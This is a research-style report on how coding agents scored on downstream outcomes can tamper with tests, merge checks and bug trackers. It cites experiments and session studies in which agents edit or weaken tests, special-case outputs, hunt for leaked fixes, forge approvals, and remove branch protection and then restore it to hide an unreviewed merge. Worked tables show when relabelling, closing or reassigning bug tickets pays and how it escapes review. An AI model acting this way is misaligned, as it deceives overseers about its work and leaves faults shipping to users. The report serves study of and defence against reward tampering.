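# Tampering with bug trackers, tests and monitoring when coding agents are scored on downstream outcomes

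## How a software fault becomes part of a coding agent's score

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and edit source code with little supervision. Examples include Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The agent works in a repository, which holds a project's source code and the history of every change to it. It submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people and programs can inspect. The change takes effect once someone merges it into the main branch, which all the developers share. Most projects run automated tests before the merge. These are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

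After a change is merged, a fault that the tests missed usually shows up in the issue tracker, in the alerting system, or in the repository as a revert, which is a change that undoes an earlier one. An issue tracker is a database of tickets where users and developers report bugs, request features and record who is working on what. An alerting system reads telemetry, the measurements and logs that running software emits, and alerts an engineer when, for example, the error rate crosses a threshold.

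Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the behavior in higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can come from tests run on the spot or from downstream outcomes, which are events after the code is merged, such as bug reports, reverts, alerts, outages and complaints. Downstream outcomes are closer to what the software's owner cares about, but the training program receives them only as records, and a coding agent often has permission to edit the systems that hold those records. The agent can then raise its score by writing better software or by making the records look better, and editing a record often takes less work.

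### What developers reward today

The most common rewards for coding agents are based on running the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts the rewards by where they come from. Some come from tools that check whether the program compiles and passes its tests, or measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Others compare the agent's output with a reference answer, by textual similarity or by how high the agent ranks the right file. The rest come from a second model trained to predict which output people would prefer, and these preference rewards are growing fastest. The survey's five types of signal don't include bug reports, reverts or outages.

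The coding pipeline in *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, is typical. The scoring program starts a fresh container (an isolated computing environment), resets the repository to its starting point, and applies the agent's patch. It then restores the protected test files, undoing any edits the agent made to them, and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every test that should go from failing to passing does so and every test that passed before still passes. Otherwise it is 0.

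*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) points out that a binary test result gives two passing patches the same credit, even though one may add needless complexity or alter code that nobody asked the agent to touch. Tests also cover only the cases that somebody thought of. For example, a billing change might convert every amount to cents by multiplying it by 100 before sending it to the payment processor. The change passes tests in dollars and euros, but it charges the first customer who pays in yen 100 times the correct amount, because the yen has no cents.

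Some developers have therefore moved the reward closer to the user. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes four kinds of reward that the team has studied on its own models. Test suites score bug fixes, and a judge model scores web pages from a recording of the page in use in a live browser. For everyday programming work, the team derives rewards from the reactions of the company's own engineers in 125,528 recorded sessions. For long projects, a second agent checks the whole codebase against the specification. The team argues that as rewards move from plain tests towards open-ended judgement, they get closer to what the user wanted but become harder to verify mechanically. Cursor already turns its production users' responses into reward, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

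The few studies that follow coding agents' work after merging disagree about how much merge-time checks miss. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) observes that people evaluate coding agents almost exclusively at the moment of generation. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days and confirmed a later fix for 3.68% of the agents' pull requests and 2.34% of the humans'. Within the same repositories, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans' (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts over 90 days and found no uniform gap between agents and humans, with revert rates of 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for humans and 14.5% for Devin. *Will It Survive?* tracked individual lines and found that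 people do not modify or delete agents' code any sooner than human code.

The case for downstream rewards holds whether or not agents write worse code than people. Some merged code fails later whoever wrote it, and a reward fixed at the merge gives that code full credit. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which ran a code-quality analyser over 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, likewise concludes that a successful merge does not reliably indicate good code.

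### From the fault to the model update

The reward channel is the whole path by which a downstream outcome leads to a change in the model. In an invented example, an agent maintains a software company's billing service with the same permissions as an ordinary developer. Over one scoring period it merges 100 changes, each worth 10 points. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Twenty of the 100 changes contain a fault, including the yen error. The agent writes the code, so it fully controls whether a fault occurs, and this is the step where the designers want the score to change its behaviour.

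The fault then has to be detected, for example by a test, an alert or a customer who receives a wrong invoice. Permissions determine who can alter the tests and alerts. GitHub's permission table, *Repository roles for organizations*, lists five roles in increasing order of access: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. An account needs at least the Write role to push code, and that role also lets it edit the automated workflows that run the tests, create the status checks on which a merge can depend, and dismiss code-scanning alerts. Operations engineers normally control the rules for production alerts, but if a team keeps those rules as files in the repository, everyone who can push code can change them.

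Not every agent has all of this access. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can push to only a single branch and cannot approve or merge a pull request. By default, GitHub runs no workflow on the agent's code until a person with Write access approves it. But an agent that uses a developer's ordinary credentials has the same access as the developer.

A detected fault affects the score only if someone records it. In the example, customers and engineers open tickets for 15 of the 20 faults within 30 days. The other five go unreported because nobody encountered them or those who did never filed a ticket. On GitHub, anyone with Read access can open an issue but only an Admin can delete one, so a ticket is fairly hard to remove. Removing information from a ticket is easier, because anyone with Write access can edit or delete other people's comments, including a customer's explanation of what went wrong.

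The next step is to classify the ticket as a bug, a feature request, a duplicate or a misunderstanding, and to rate its severity. Triage, the second-lowest role, is enough to apply and remove labels, close or reopen any issue, reassign it, or mark it as a duplicate. An account that cannot push code to the repository can therefore decide whether a failure is counted. People can also disagree in good faith about many of these classifications. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main outcome, because refactoring and redesign can cause them without a defect.

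Attribution means deciding which change, and so which agent, caused the fault, and researchers are far from agreeing on how to do it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first counted any fix that developers merged in the same repository within 30 days and that touched at least one of the same files, excluding lockfiles, changelogs and similar files. They found that 22.9% of merged agent pull requests were followed by such a fix. Human annotators and a judge model then read the pairs and kept only the fixes that repaired the specific earlier change. This reduced the share to 4.5%, so an agent's penalty for the same events could differ fivefold depending on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares the tracking methods of published studies, which range from following the history of a whole file to following the identity of a single line. It can also be unclear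 who wrote the original change. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests that their dataset credited to agents and found that people had made some or all of the substantive changes in 28% of them.

The scoring team usually attributes faults with a script that the agent cannot edit. But the script reads text written by whoever made the change. Kraishan counts reverts using commit messages, the notes that accompany each change, and concedes that this misses silent rewrites. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. If a script identifies repairs by their titles, an agent that calls its repair "tidy up currency handling" removes a fault from the count, whether or not it means to. In the billing example, 12 of the 15 reported faults end up labelled "bug" and attributed to the agent.

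Only outcomes inside the scoring window count, which the training team sets here at 30 days after each change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes in their 30-day study came within the first week, but the study cannot show how many came after day 30. Rahman and colleagues found that, among lines that were later modified, the median time to modification was about 40 days. Only around a third of the commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes, so this median is a rough guide to when faults surface, but it suggests that a month is not long. A longer window would catch more faults but delay the feedback used to train the model.

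The scoring program then gives the agent 1,000 points for its 100 merged changes and subtracts 4 points for each of the 12 counted bugs, which leaves 952. The training team owns this program, and nobody else should be able to edit it. The points for merges are also noisy, because some of them reward work that people did. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that, among 717 pull requests inspected by hand, 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit reviewer involvement.

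Finally, the training algorithm compares the score with those of other runs and updates the model. Both steps run on machines that the agent should have no access to.

### Tampering, gaming and honest maintenance

Eight of the 20 faults in the example were missing from the score even though no one cheated. Tampering, by contrast, means changing the reward channel so that the score no longer reflects the outcome. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Tampering weakens or breaks the link between the two.

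Everitt and colleagues expressly exclude gaming, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in what it measures, without interfering with the channel. The billing agent would be gaming its score if it split one change into three small ones to collect 30 points instead of 10. Every record would be true, but the designers chose a poor thing to count. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction and adds that better reward models can in principle solve gaming. That remedy does not work for tampering, because even the best formula will produce a wrong score from false tickets.

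Two forms of tampering recur in this report. Suppression stops an outcome from being recorded, or removes the record. For example, the agent raises the threshold of the alert that would have caught the yen error, or deletes the log line the alert depends on. Reclassification keeps the record but changes its type, severity, cause or owner. For example, the yen ticket stays visible in the tracker, but as a feature request, "support for yen". In Everitt and colleagues' terms, both mostly tamper with the inputs to the reward function rather than the function itself. Tests are a borderline case because, when the test result is the reward, editing the tests comes close to editing the function.

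Tampering is hard to police because honest maintenance consists of the same actions. The Qwen Team found training tasks whose tests had typographical errors written into them as the expected output, and correcting such a test improves the project. Similarly, if two customers report the yen error, closing the second ticket as a duplicate correctly leaves one fault and one penalty. Closing a ticket as a duplicate when it describes a different fault takes the same permission and leaves the same entry in the log. A rise in the score does not prove tampering either, because an agent that clears itself of a bug it did not cause also gains 4 points, and deserves them. Somebody has to look at the software to judge whether the edit made the record more accurate.

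### When tampering pays

An agent can learn to tamper with the tracker without wanting to deceive anyone. Suppose that in some training runs the billing agent tidies up the tracker and relabels six of its 12 counted bugs as feature requests, because customers tend to phrase complaints as wishes ("please support yen"). Those runs score 976, and otherwise identical runs score 952. The training algorithm makes everything the agent did in the higher-scoring runs more likely, including the relabelling. It uses the actions and the score, not the agent's reasons. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether exploiting such an opportunity takes advanced causal reasoning, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". The agent has to relabel bugs at least once before training can reinforce it, and other variation between runs can obscure a difference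 of 24 points in 950, so the effect may be weak and slow, though it always favours relabelling.

The agent could also have earned those 24 points honestly, by preventing half of its faults. If the same proportion of the rest is reported and attributed as before, the counted bugs fall from 12 to six. But the extra checking takes time, and if five fewer of the agent's changes are merged as a result, it loses 50 points to gain 24. The table shows the options under the original penalty and under one ten times as high.

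| What the agent does | Actual faults | Counted bugs | Score at −4 per bug | Score at −40 per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 20 | 12 | 952 | 520 |
| Relabels six counted bugs | 20 | 6 | 976 | 760 |
| Prevents half the faults at no cost | 10 | 6 | 976 | 760 |
| Prevents half the faults, merges five fewer changes | 10 | 6 | 926 | 710 |

At 4 points per bug, the careful agent scores lower than the careless one. A designer who noticed this would raise the penalty, and at 40 points per bug the careful agent scores 190 points higher. But relabelling now gains 240 points instead of 24, which is 50 more than care gains. Raising the penalty increases the loss from each fault and the gain from hiding it by the same factor. Each option also reduces the value of the other. Once the agent routinely relabels half of its bugs, for example, preventing half of its faults is worth only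 half as much as before.

Everitt and colleagues give two requirements for an agent to have what they call an instrumental goal, a means to reward: the agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must increase its observed reward. Where someone may discover the tampering, the second requirement turns into a comparison of gains and costs. Write G for the penalty that the tampering hides, e for the effort (in points the agent could have earned in the same time), d for the chance that someone catches it, and F for the extra penalty if they do, on top of the original one, which then comes back. On average, tampering pays when

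(1 − d) × G > e + d × F

For the six relabelled bugs, G is 24. This example assumes that relabelling them takes a tenth of the time of a merged change, so e is 1, and that a reviewer who finds one false label finds them all. If reviewers catch the agent half the time, a fine above 22 points deters it. If they catch it one time in ten, the fine has to exceed 206, and if nobody ever checks, no fine is large enough. With the penalty at 40 points per bug and a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed 2,150, about four times the agent's entire score for the period.

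The inequality describes the average direction in which training pushes, so it can't predict what a particular model will do in a given case. The billing example is inferred from how such systems work, but there are some measurements for tests. The Qwen Team had an automated reviewer check its agent's training attempts in an environment already hardened against several known tricks. The reviewer flagged tampering with the test oracle, the part of a test that decides what counts as correct, in 3.69% of attempts, and tampering with the evaluation machinery in 8.25%. Tampering did not seem to help. The flagged attempts passed 47.29% and 41.47% of the time, respectively, compared with 59.99% overall, though this is only a correlation, and the agent may have resorted to tampering on tasks it was already failing. Attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution, which is gaming but leaves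 the channel intact, passed 72.34% of the time. When the team continued training without a monitor, a growing share of the agent's successes came from the kinds of shortcuts the monitor was built to catch.

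## Tampering with tests and merge checks

Tests affect a coding agent's score in two ways. In most current training, the test result is itself the reward. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026), for example, uses no other reward. When the reward comes from downstream outcomes, tests still determine which changes can earn it. Many projects block a merge until the tests pass and another developer approves the change. These conditions are called merge checks, and a change that fails one earns no points because it never reaches users.

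Suppose a test in the billing service catches the yen error before the merge. The agent earns nothing if it gives up on the change and 10 points if it disables the test and merges anyway. Because 12 of every 20 faults are counted against the agent, merging carries a 60% chance of losing 4 points, which leaves 7.6 on average. With a penalty above about 17 points per bug (10 ÷ 0.6), forcing a faulty change through would lose points on average, but only if faults keep getting counted at that rate. If the agent also relabels half of its counted bugs as feature requests, the break-even penalty doubles to about 33 points. When the reward depends only on the test result, as in Du and colleagues' training, there is no later penalty to offset the gain.

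A disabled test also stays disabled after the agent's scoring window closes, so it will miss the same error in every later change, including changes that other developers make.

### Ways past a failing check

The simplest way for an agent to hide a failure is to delete the test or mark it to be skipped. A skipped test stays in the file but does not run. The agent can also weaken the test's assertion, the statement that must hold for the test to pass, for instance by replacing "the processor receives 5,000" with "the processor receives a positive number". All of these are suppression, because the software still fails but no record of the failure appears.

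An agent whose task includes writing tests can add empty ones, which pass whatever the code does. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a framework for numerical computing, has no hidden tests, so an agent can influence the suite that scores it. Two judge models checked all 1,393 runs for empty tests, existing tests that the agent had weakened, and patches with no real content. The rate of these problems was 1.5% or less for five of the seven agents. It was higher for Qwen3 (17.0%) and Gemini 3.1 (5.4%), mainly because of empty tests.

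Altering the program that runs the tests is more powerful than altering any single test, because one edit can hide every failure in the suite. The edit can make the program report success regardless of the results, or run only the tests that pass.

An agent with enough permissions can turn off the requirement for a review. It can also forge another party's approval, for example by filling in a reviewer's verdict or adding the log entry that a later step checks for. A forged approval is probably harder to notice than a missing one, since the record looks complete.

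Special-casing is gaming rather than tampering, because the agent doesn't change the test. The billing agent could add a line to its own code that sends the right amount for the yen test's sample invoice, while every other yen invoice still goes out at 100 times the price. The test would really pass. Write-protecting the test file would not prevent this, but a held-out test with a different invoice would catch it.

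Many studies count both behaviours as "cheating", along with a third, finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, warns against conflating this third behaviour with attacks on the tests. An agent that attacks the tests gets credit for incorrect code, while one that copies a leaked fix may submit good code, but its score overstates its ability.

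### When editing a test is legitimate

Test edits are common in honest work. In an experiment reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. They removed 101 assertion lines, but their edited tests never passed when the original tests failed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 fixes that agents made for slow or wasteful code. Of these, 472 changed a test file, and only three of those removed tests.

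*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, treats an edit to a test as a legitimate repair rather than cheating if the edited test can still distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

Suppose the billing service starts to require a currency on every invoice. An older test builds a sample $50 invoice that doesn't specify a currency and checks that the payment processor receives 5,000 cents. The test now fails because the new code correctly rejects the invoice. The agent adds "US dollars" to the sample invoice and leaves the expected amount unchanged. This edit is acceptable because code that sent 50 cents or 500,000 would still fail the test.

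A test might bill a customer 5,000 yen and check that the processor receives 5,000. The agent's code multiplies the amount by 100, so it sends 500,000 and fails the test. If the agent changes the expected amount to 500,000, the faulty code passes and a correct version would fail. Changing the assertion to "the amount is greater than zero" looks more innocent because correct code still passes, but it is just as unacceptable because code that overcharges a hundredfold passes too.

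A reviewer can check an edited test by confirming that it fails on a version of the code with a known fault and passes on a correct version. This check only covers faults that somebody has thought to try, and the reviewer has to know which version is correct. If the original developer had written 500,000 in the yen test by mistake, changing it to 5,000 would be a repair, and the reviewer could only find out which number is right from the payment processor's documentation.

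Some tests compare the program's output with a stored copy, known as a golden file, which developers regenerate whenever they change the output on purpose. The regenerated file matches whatever the code now produces, including any faults, so the test passes and someone has to read the new output to know whether it is right. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that 85% of the test files Codex touched were existing files it had modified, and most of those were regenerated golden files in a single project.

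Deleting a test can be legitimate too. If the company stops accepting yen, the yen test has nothing left to check.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids having to judge each edit by using tasks that no honest agent can pass. The researchers took self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and real issues in open-source projects from SWE-bench, then had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, the model changed one expected value, so that a function that should return 2 has to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, it added an assertion that contradicts an existing one. The researchers discarded any SWE-bench task that the original fix or an empty change could still pass. Each version has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks.

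The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to modify any test, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the specification. An agent that follows these instructions will fail every task, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

The models all date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, the strongest of them, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%, while the average over all the models was 38%. Cheating was much rarer on the smaller LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

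These rates combine tampering and gaming, in proportions that depend on the model. A judge model classified more than 79% of the successful cheats by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks as edits to the tests. If that share applies to Claude Opus 4.1's 50% cheating rate, it passed by editing the tests in about 40% of tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Besides editing tests and special-casing, they wrote code that tracked earlier calls so it could return different answers to the same input. They also wrapped values in objects that compare as equal to anything. This last method is hard to classify as tampering or gaming, because the agent edits only its own code but disables the comparison that the test relies on.

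The mix of methods explains the results of restricting access to the tests. When the researchers made the tests read-only and had the scoring program restore the originals, agents could no longer gain by editing them and solved ordinary tasks as well as before. This worked best for models like Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on editing, and it did not prevent special-casing or the comparison trick. Hiding the tests brought passes on the impossible tasks close to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, presumably because they had lost the tests' feedback.

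The prompt's instructions also affected how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time when the prompt only forbade changing the tests, and 1% of the time when the prompt also included an instruction to stop if a test was flawed. For o3, the rate fell from above 85% to 33%. The wording had less effect on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under a looser prompt and 54% under the strict one. Letting the agent hand the task to a human and end the session was more effective there. It reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

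ImpossibleBench's figures measure how often an agent breaks an explicit rule to get a pass, not how often it damages good tests. The altered tests are wrong, so an agent that edits one may be correcting it. In one of the paper's examples, an altered test required a copied object to differ from the original in a setting where the two should match. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion, which made the test correct again. By the criterion above, that is a repair, and it counts as cheating only because the agent had been told to leave the tests alone and report the problem. An agent that breaks this rule when the test is wrong might also break it when its own code is wrong, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

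Automated reviewers had trouble with the same distinction. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% of the successful cheats and Claude Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%. In one case, the task was to stop using two outdated setting names. The agent's code still gave priority to an outdated name, as the altered test required, and the agent called this "backward compatibility". The reviewer accepted the explanation.

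### Measurements on newer models

Similar experiments on models from 2026 show larger differences between developers. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it. They ran each model 120 times and forbade changes to the test file. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86% (103 of 120). In all 103 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its solution to satisfy the false test rather than editing the test file.

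Ozer and Nti then added a sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicted it, and none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. The original instructions had told the agents to follow the specification but had also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Much of what the study counts as cheating may therefore be a guess about which instruction took priority. Even so, the agents should have told the user about the conflict. The three models that cheated in the main experiment recognised it in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly told the user about it in only 27%.

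The Claude models' perfect scores do not carry over to other tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, though it left no edited test in place in any of them.

The results from Ozer and Nti and Ghosh don't establish that newer models have moved from tampering to gaming. Both studies used small, self-contained problems, where one extra line in the solution is enough to satisfy a false test. The heavy test editing in ImpossibleBench occurred in the large SWE-bench repositories, and neither study shows whether newer models would still edit tests there.

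*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) compares models from more developers on large repositories, but it measures the search for leaked answers. Gui gave eight models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax 20 hard tasks from three big projects, including the Linux kernel, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Each model attempted each task three times. The agents could read the code but not change anything, so they could not tamper with tests. Gui also removed later versions of the code and cut off the network, so there was no answer to find.

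Nearly every model searched for the official fix. Typically an agent first tried to solve the task itself, got stuck, and then searched the repository's history for the fix. When that failed, it looked through the version-control system's internal storage and then the rest of the disk, in some cases for hidden tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned during one search that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository it came from. GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that a fix existed, tried to download it, and worked out its own solution only after finding that the network was blocked. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged on one task, for a search of installed software that Gui regards as normal for that task.

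Some of this would be ordinary behaviour outside a test. An engineer who suspects someone has already fixed a bug will usually look for the fix, and Gui acknowledges that the mildest category uses common commands. The study also gives no overall rates and leaves out the GPT and Qwen models. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui studied only the finished models, not their training.

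The two sets of experiments gave different results on task difficulty. Gui found more attempts on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier ones. Both may be right. An agent that can't solve a problem can fall back on searching for the answer, but to rig a test it must first find and understand the relevant code, which is easier in a simple task.

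### Weakened checks in real sessions

For evidence from everyday use, Transluce examined 8,600 recorded coding sessions. Some came from its own staff's work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. Transluce looked for "monitor evasion", which it defines as weakening a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. The term covers skipped or loosened tests, bypassed reviews and forged approvals. (The study also measured how often agents exaggerated their success, a separate problem.)

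Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions according to a written procedure. It first had to identify a check, such as a required review, and confirm that the check applied to the work. It then looked for an act that reduced scrutiny of the work, and for any sign that the user had authorised that act. Permission was valid only if the user knew about the bypass, so "just get it done" was not enough. A bypass still counted if the agent openly mentioned it, undid it afterwards, or did it because the check kept producing false alarms. Correcting a broken test did not count, provided that the test could still distinguish working code from faulty code.

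The judge rated a case severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, if the session contained evidence of malicious intent, or if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going into production. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers had refined the procedure over several rounds by reading flagged sessions and comparing the verdicts with a small hand-labelled set.

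The judge found monitor evasion in 14.7% of the 4,990 SWE-chat sessions it assessed and severe cases in 1.9%. Many of the other cases were minor. In one, the agent skipped the automatic checks that run when a developer saves a change, but a person still had to approve the pull request containing the work. In Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, the overall rate was 0.7% and the severe rate rounded to zero.

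One of the severe cases involved a pull request that changed a project's infrastructure. The main branch was protected so that nobody could merge without an approving review and a passing automated check. The user had said nothing about merging. Once the automated runs had succeeded, the agent told the user that it was merging, removed both requirements, and merged the change without any reviewer's approval. It then restored the requirements, so anyone who checked the branch settings afterwards would have found the protection in place. The merge triggered an automatic deployment.

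Agents in other sessions tampered in other ways described above. One agent, assigned to coordinate other agents, deleted the trigger for an automatic check that stopped it from writing code itself. Another could either fix the type errors in a set of test files or turn off type checking for them, and it turned off the checking to save time. Several agents wrote log entries that only an independent agent was supposed to write. These are observations of deployed agents, whereas ImpossibleBench and its successors are experiments with contrived tasks.

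However, the severe rate of 1.9% depends heavily on one user. That user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, almost half of the total, possibly because their projects had unusually explicit review rules for an agent to break. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1.1%. On the other hand, many sessions had no check that an agent could evade, so the rate among sessions that did have one must be higher than 1.9%.

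Transluce also concedes that a transcript often isn't enough to judge how much harm was done. Agents frequently said the tests they skipped were irrelevant or had already been failing, but seldom checked whether this was true. One user kept giving new work to an agent that had repeatedly overridden the branch protection, which may mean the user was happy with the overrides.

Comparisons between models are also unreliable because the models were used by different people on different tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which handled nearly four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions, had a rate of 16.0%, against 6.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. A proper comparison would require giving both models the same tasks.

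The agents in these sessions were working for ordinary users and were not scored on later bug reports, reverts or outages. The study therefore shows that deployed agents sometimes weaken checks, but not that a downstream reward causes this. When agents explained a bypass, they tended to call it "pragmatic" or "expedient", often because the change seemed small. Training that rewarded passing tests could have produced this habit, as could eagerness to finish. An agent that was also rewarded for every merge would have one more reason to bypass checks.

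## Closing, relabelling and reassigning bug reports

When a fault gets past the tests, the scoring program's only evidence of it is usually a ticket. The program can't judge a customer's complaint as an engineer would, so it uses the ticket's fields: whether the ticket is open, its type and severity, whether it duplicates another ticket, its component, its owner, and the change that caused the fault. A false entry in any of these fields can lower the agent's penalty.

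In the billing example, the agent has so far lost 4 points for each of its 12 counted bugs, whatever the damage. A designer would probably want to deduct more for an error that overcharges customers a hundredfold than for a misaligned column on an invoice. Suppose the agent instead loses 10 points for a severe bug and 2 for an ordinary one, and three of the 12 bugs are severe, including the yen error. The penalty is still 48 points (3 × 10 + 9 × 2), and the score is still 952.

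### What each field is worth

The table shows what the agent gains by altering only the three severe tickets.

| What the agent does to the three tickets | Score at −4 per bug | Score weighted by severity | Effect on other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 952 | 952 | None |
| Closes them as "not planned" | 964 | 982 | None |
| Relabels them as feature requests | 964 | 982 | None |
| Marks them as duplicates of other counted bugs | 964 | 982 | None |
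| Lowers their severity to ordinary | 952 | 976 | None |
| Reassigns them to another team | 964 | 982 | That team loses 12 or 30 points |

Closing a ticket raises the agent's score only if the scoring program ignores some closed tickets, but there are good reasons to ignore some. Customers report things that turn out not to be faults, and engineers close those tickets as "not planned" or as duplicates. Counting them would penalise the agent for other people's mistakes, but a program that skips them will also skip a valid ticket that the agent has closed for the same stated reason.

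Tickets can also close without anyone deciding that the bug is gone. In GitHub's agentic workflows, a ticket can automatically trigger an agent's work. By default, the system then adds "Fixes" and the ticket's number to the agent's pull request, so merging the pull request closes the ticket. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* recommends turning this off for partial work. If it stays on and the agent corrects the yen error for invoices but not for refunds, merging the pull request still closes the ticket, and a scoring program that counts only open tickets removes the penalty.

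Weighting bugs by severity gives the agent another field to falsify. Lowering the severity of the three tickets recovers 24 of the 30 points that closing them would, and leaves them open, labelled as bugs and assigned to the agent. Under the flat penalty, the agent had to relabel six tickets to gain 24 points, but now it needs to edit only three. If a reviewer checks one ticket in ten at random, this lowers the chance of checking an altered one from 47% to 27%.

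Reassigning a ticket means changing its component or owner. The agent might pass the yen ticket to the team that maintains the connection to the payment processor, because the wrong amount first became visible there. This is the only edit in the table that lowers someone else's score, which gives them a reason to object. That safeguard disappears if the new owner isn't scored, for example if the ticket goes to an outside supplier or to a component that nobody maintains.

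### Why false triage is hard to spot

People who maintain trackers honestly make the same edits and get many of them wrong. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2013) examined 7,401 reports that developers had marked as fixed in five open-source Java projects. Following written rules, the researchers compared each report's type with the work that resolved it and found that 42.6% of the reports had the wrong type. Among reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as an improvement, a documentation problem or a code clean-up. A second researcher rechecked the 3,093 reports that the first considered misclassified, and the two disagreed about 340 of them despite using the same rules.

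Herzig and colleagues suspect that most errors start with the person who files the report. Users tend to call every problem a bug, and many trackers select "bug" by default. Developers rarely correct the type afterwards because they have little reason to.

An agent that loses points for each bug has a reason to relabel bug reports. In the billing example, all 12 counted bugs are real faults, but a reviewer wouldn't know that. At the error rate in the study, about four of 12 bug reports would have the wrong type, so an agent that relabelled four would look like a careful maintainer correcting mistakes.

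A reviewer can learn more from the new labels than from the number of edits. In the study, 3.9% of the bug reports were really feature requests and 9.0% were improvements, which together would be one or two in 12. An agent that relabelled half of its bugs as feature requests would be well outside that range. A reviewer could also check a sample of the tickets now labelled as feature requests, because only 2.8% of such tickets in the five projects turned out to be bugs. However, the rates differed between projects, 12 tickets are too few for a firm conclusion, and an agent could avoid the first check by spreading its relabelled bugs over several types.

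Some tickets are also ambiguous. Under the study's rules, a report that asks for support for a new standard is a feature request, while a report that leads to a corrective change is a bug. The yen ticket could be either, depending on whether the company ever meant the service to accept yen. The ticket's discussion may be the only record of what the company intended, and the agent can edit that discussion if it has Write access.

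The study didn't measure how often people wrongly rejected valid reports or closed them as duplicates, because it covered only reports that developers had fixed. Its data came from volunteers and open-source companies, and Herzig and colleagues speculate that industrial trackers may be more accurate because companies measure and encourage careful classification. An agent scored on bug counts has an incentive to misclassify reports.

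Links between tickets and code are unreliable too, and severe bugs are often the least likely to have one. Developers usually record the link by writing the ticket's number in the commit message. In *Fair and Balanced?* (2009), Bird, Bachmann and colleagues searched commit messages for these numbers and found links for 8% of fixed bugs in OpenOffice and 55% in NetBeans. In the Apache web server project, 63% of fixed minor bugs had a link, compared with 15% of "blockers", the most severe category. Gnome and the team's own Eclipse data showed the same trend, but AspectJ did not.

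A scoring program that relied on these links would largely undo the severity weighting. At Apache's rates for blockers and minor bugs, the billing agent would lose about 16 points on average instead of 48, and the three severe bugs would account for less than 5 points instead of 30. This can happen without any cheating, since many human developers also leave ticket numbers out of their commit messages.

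### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

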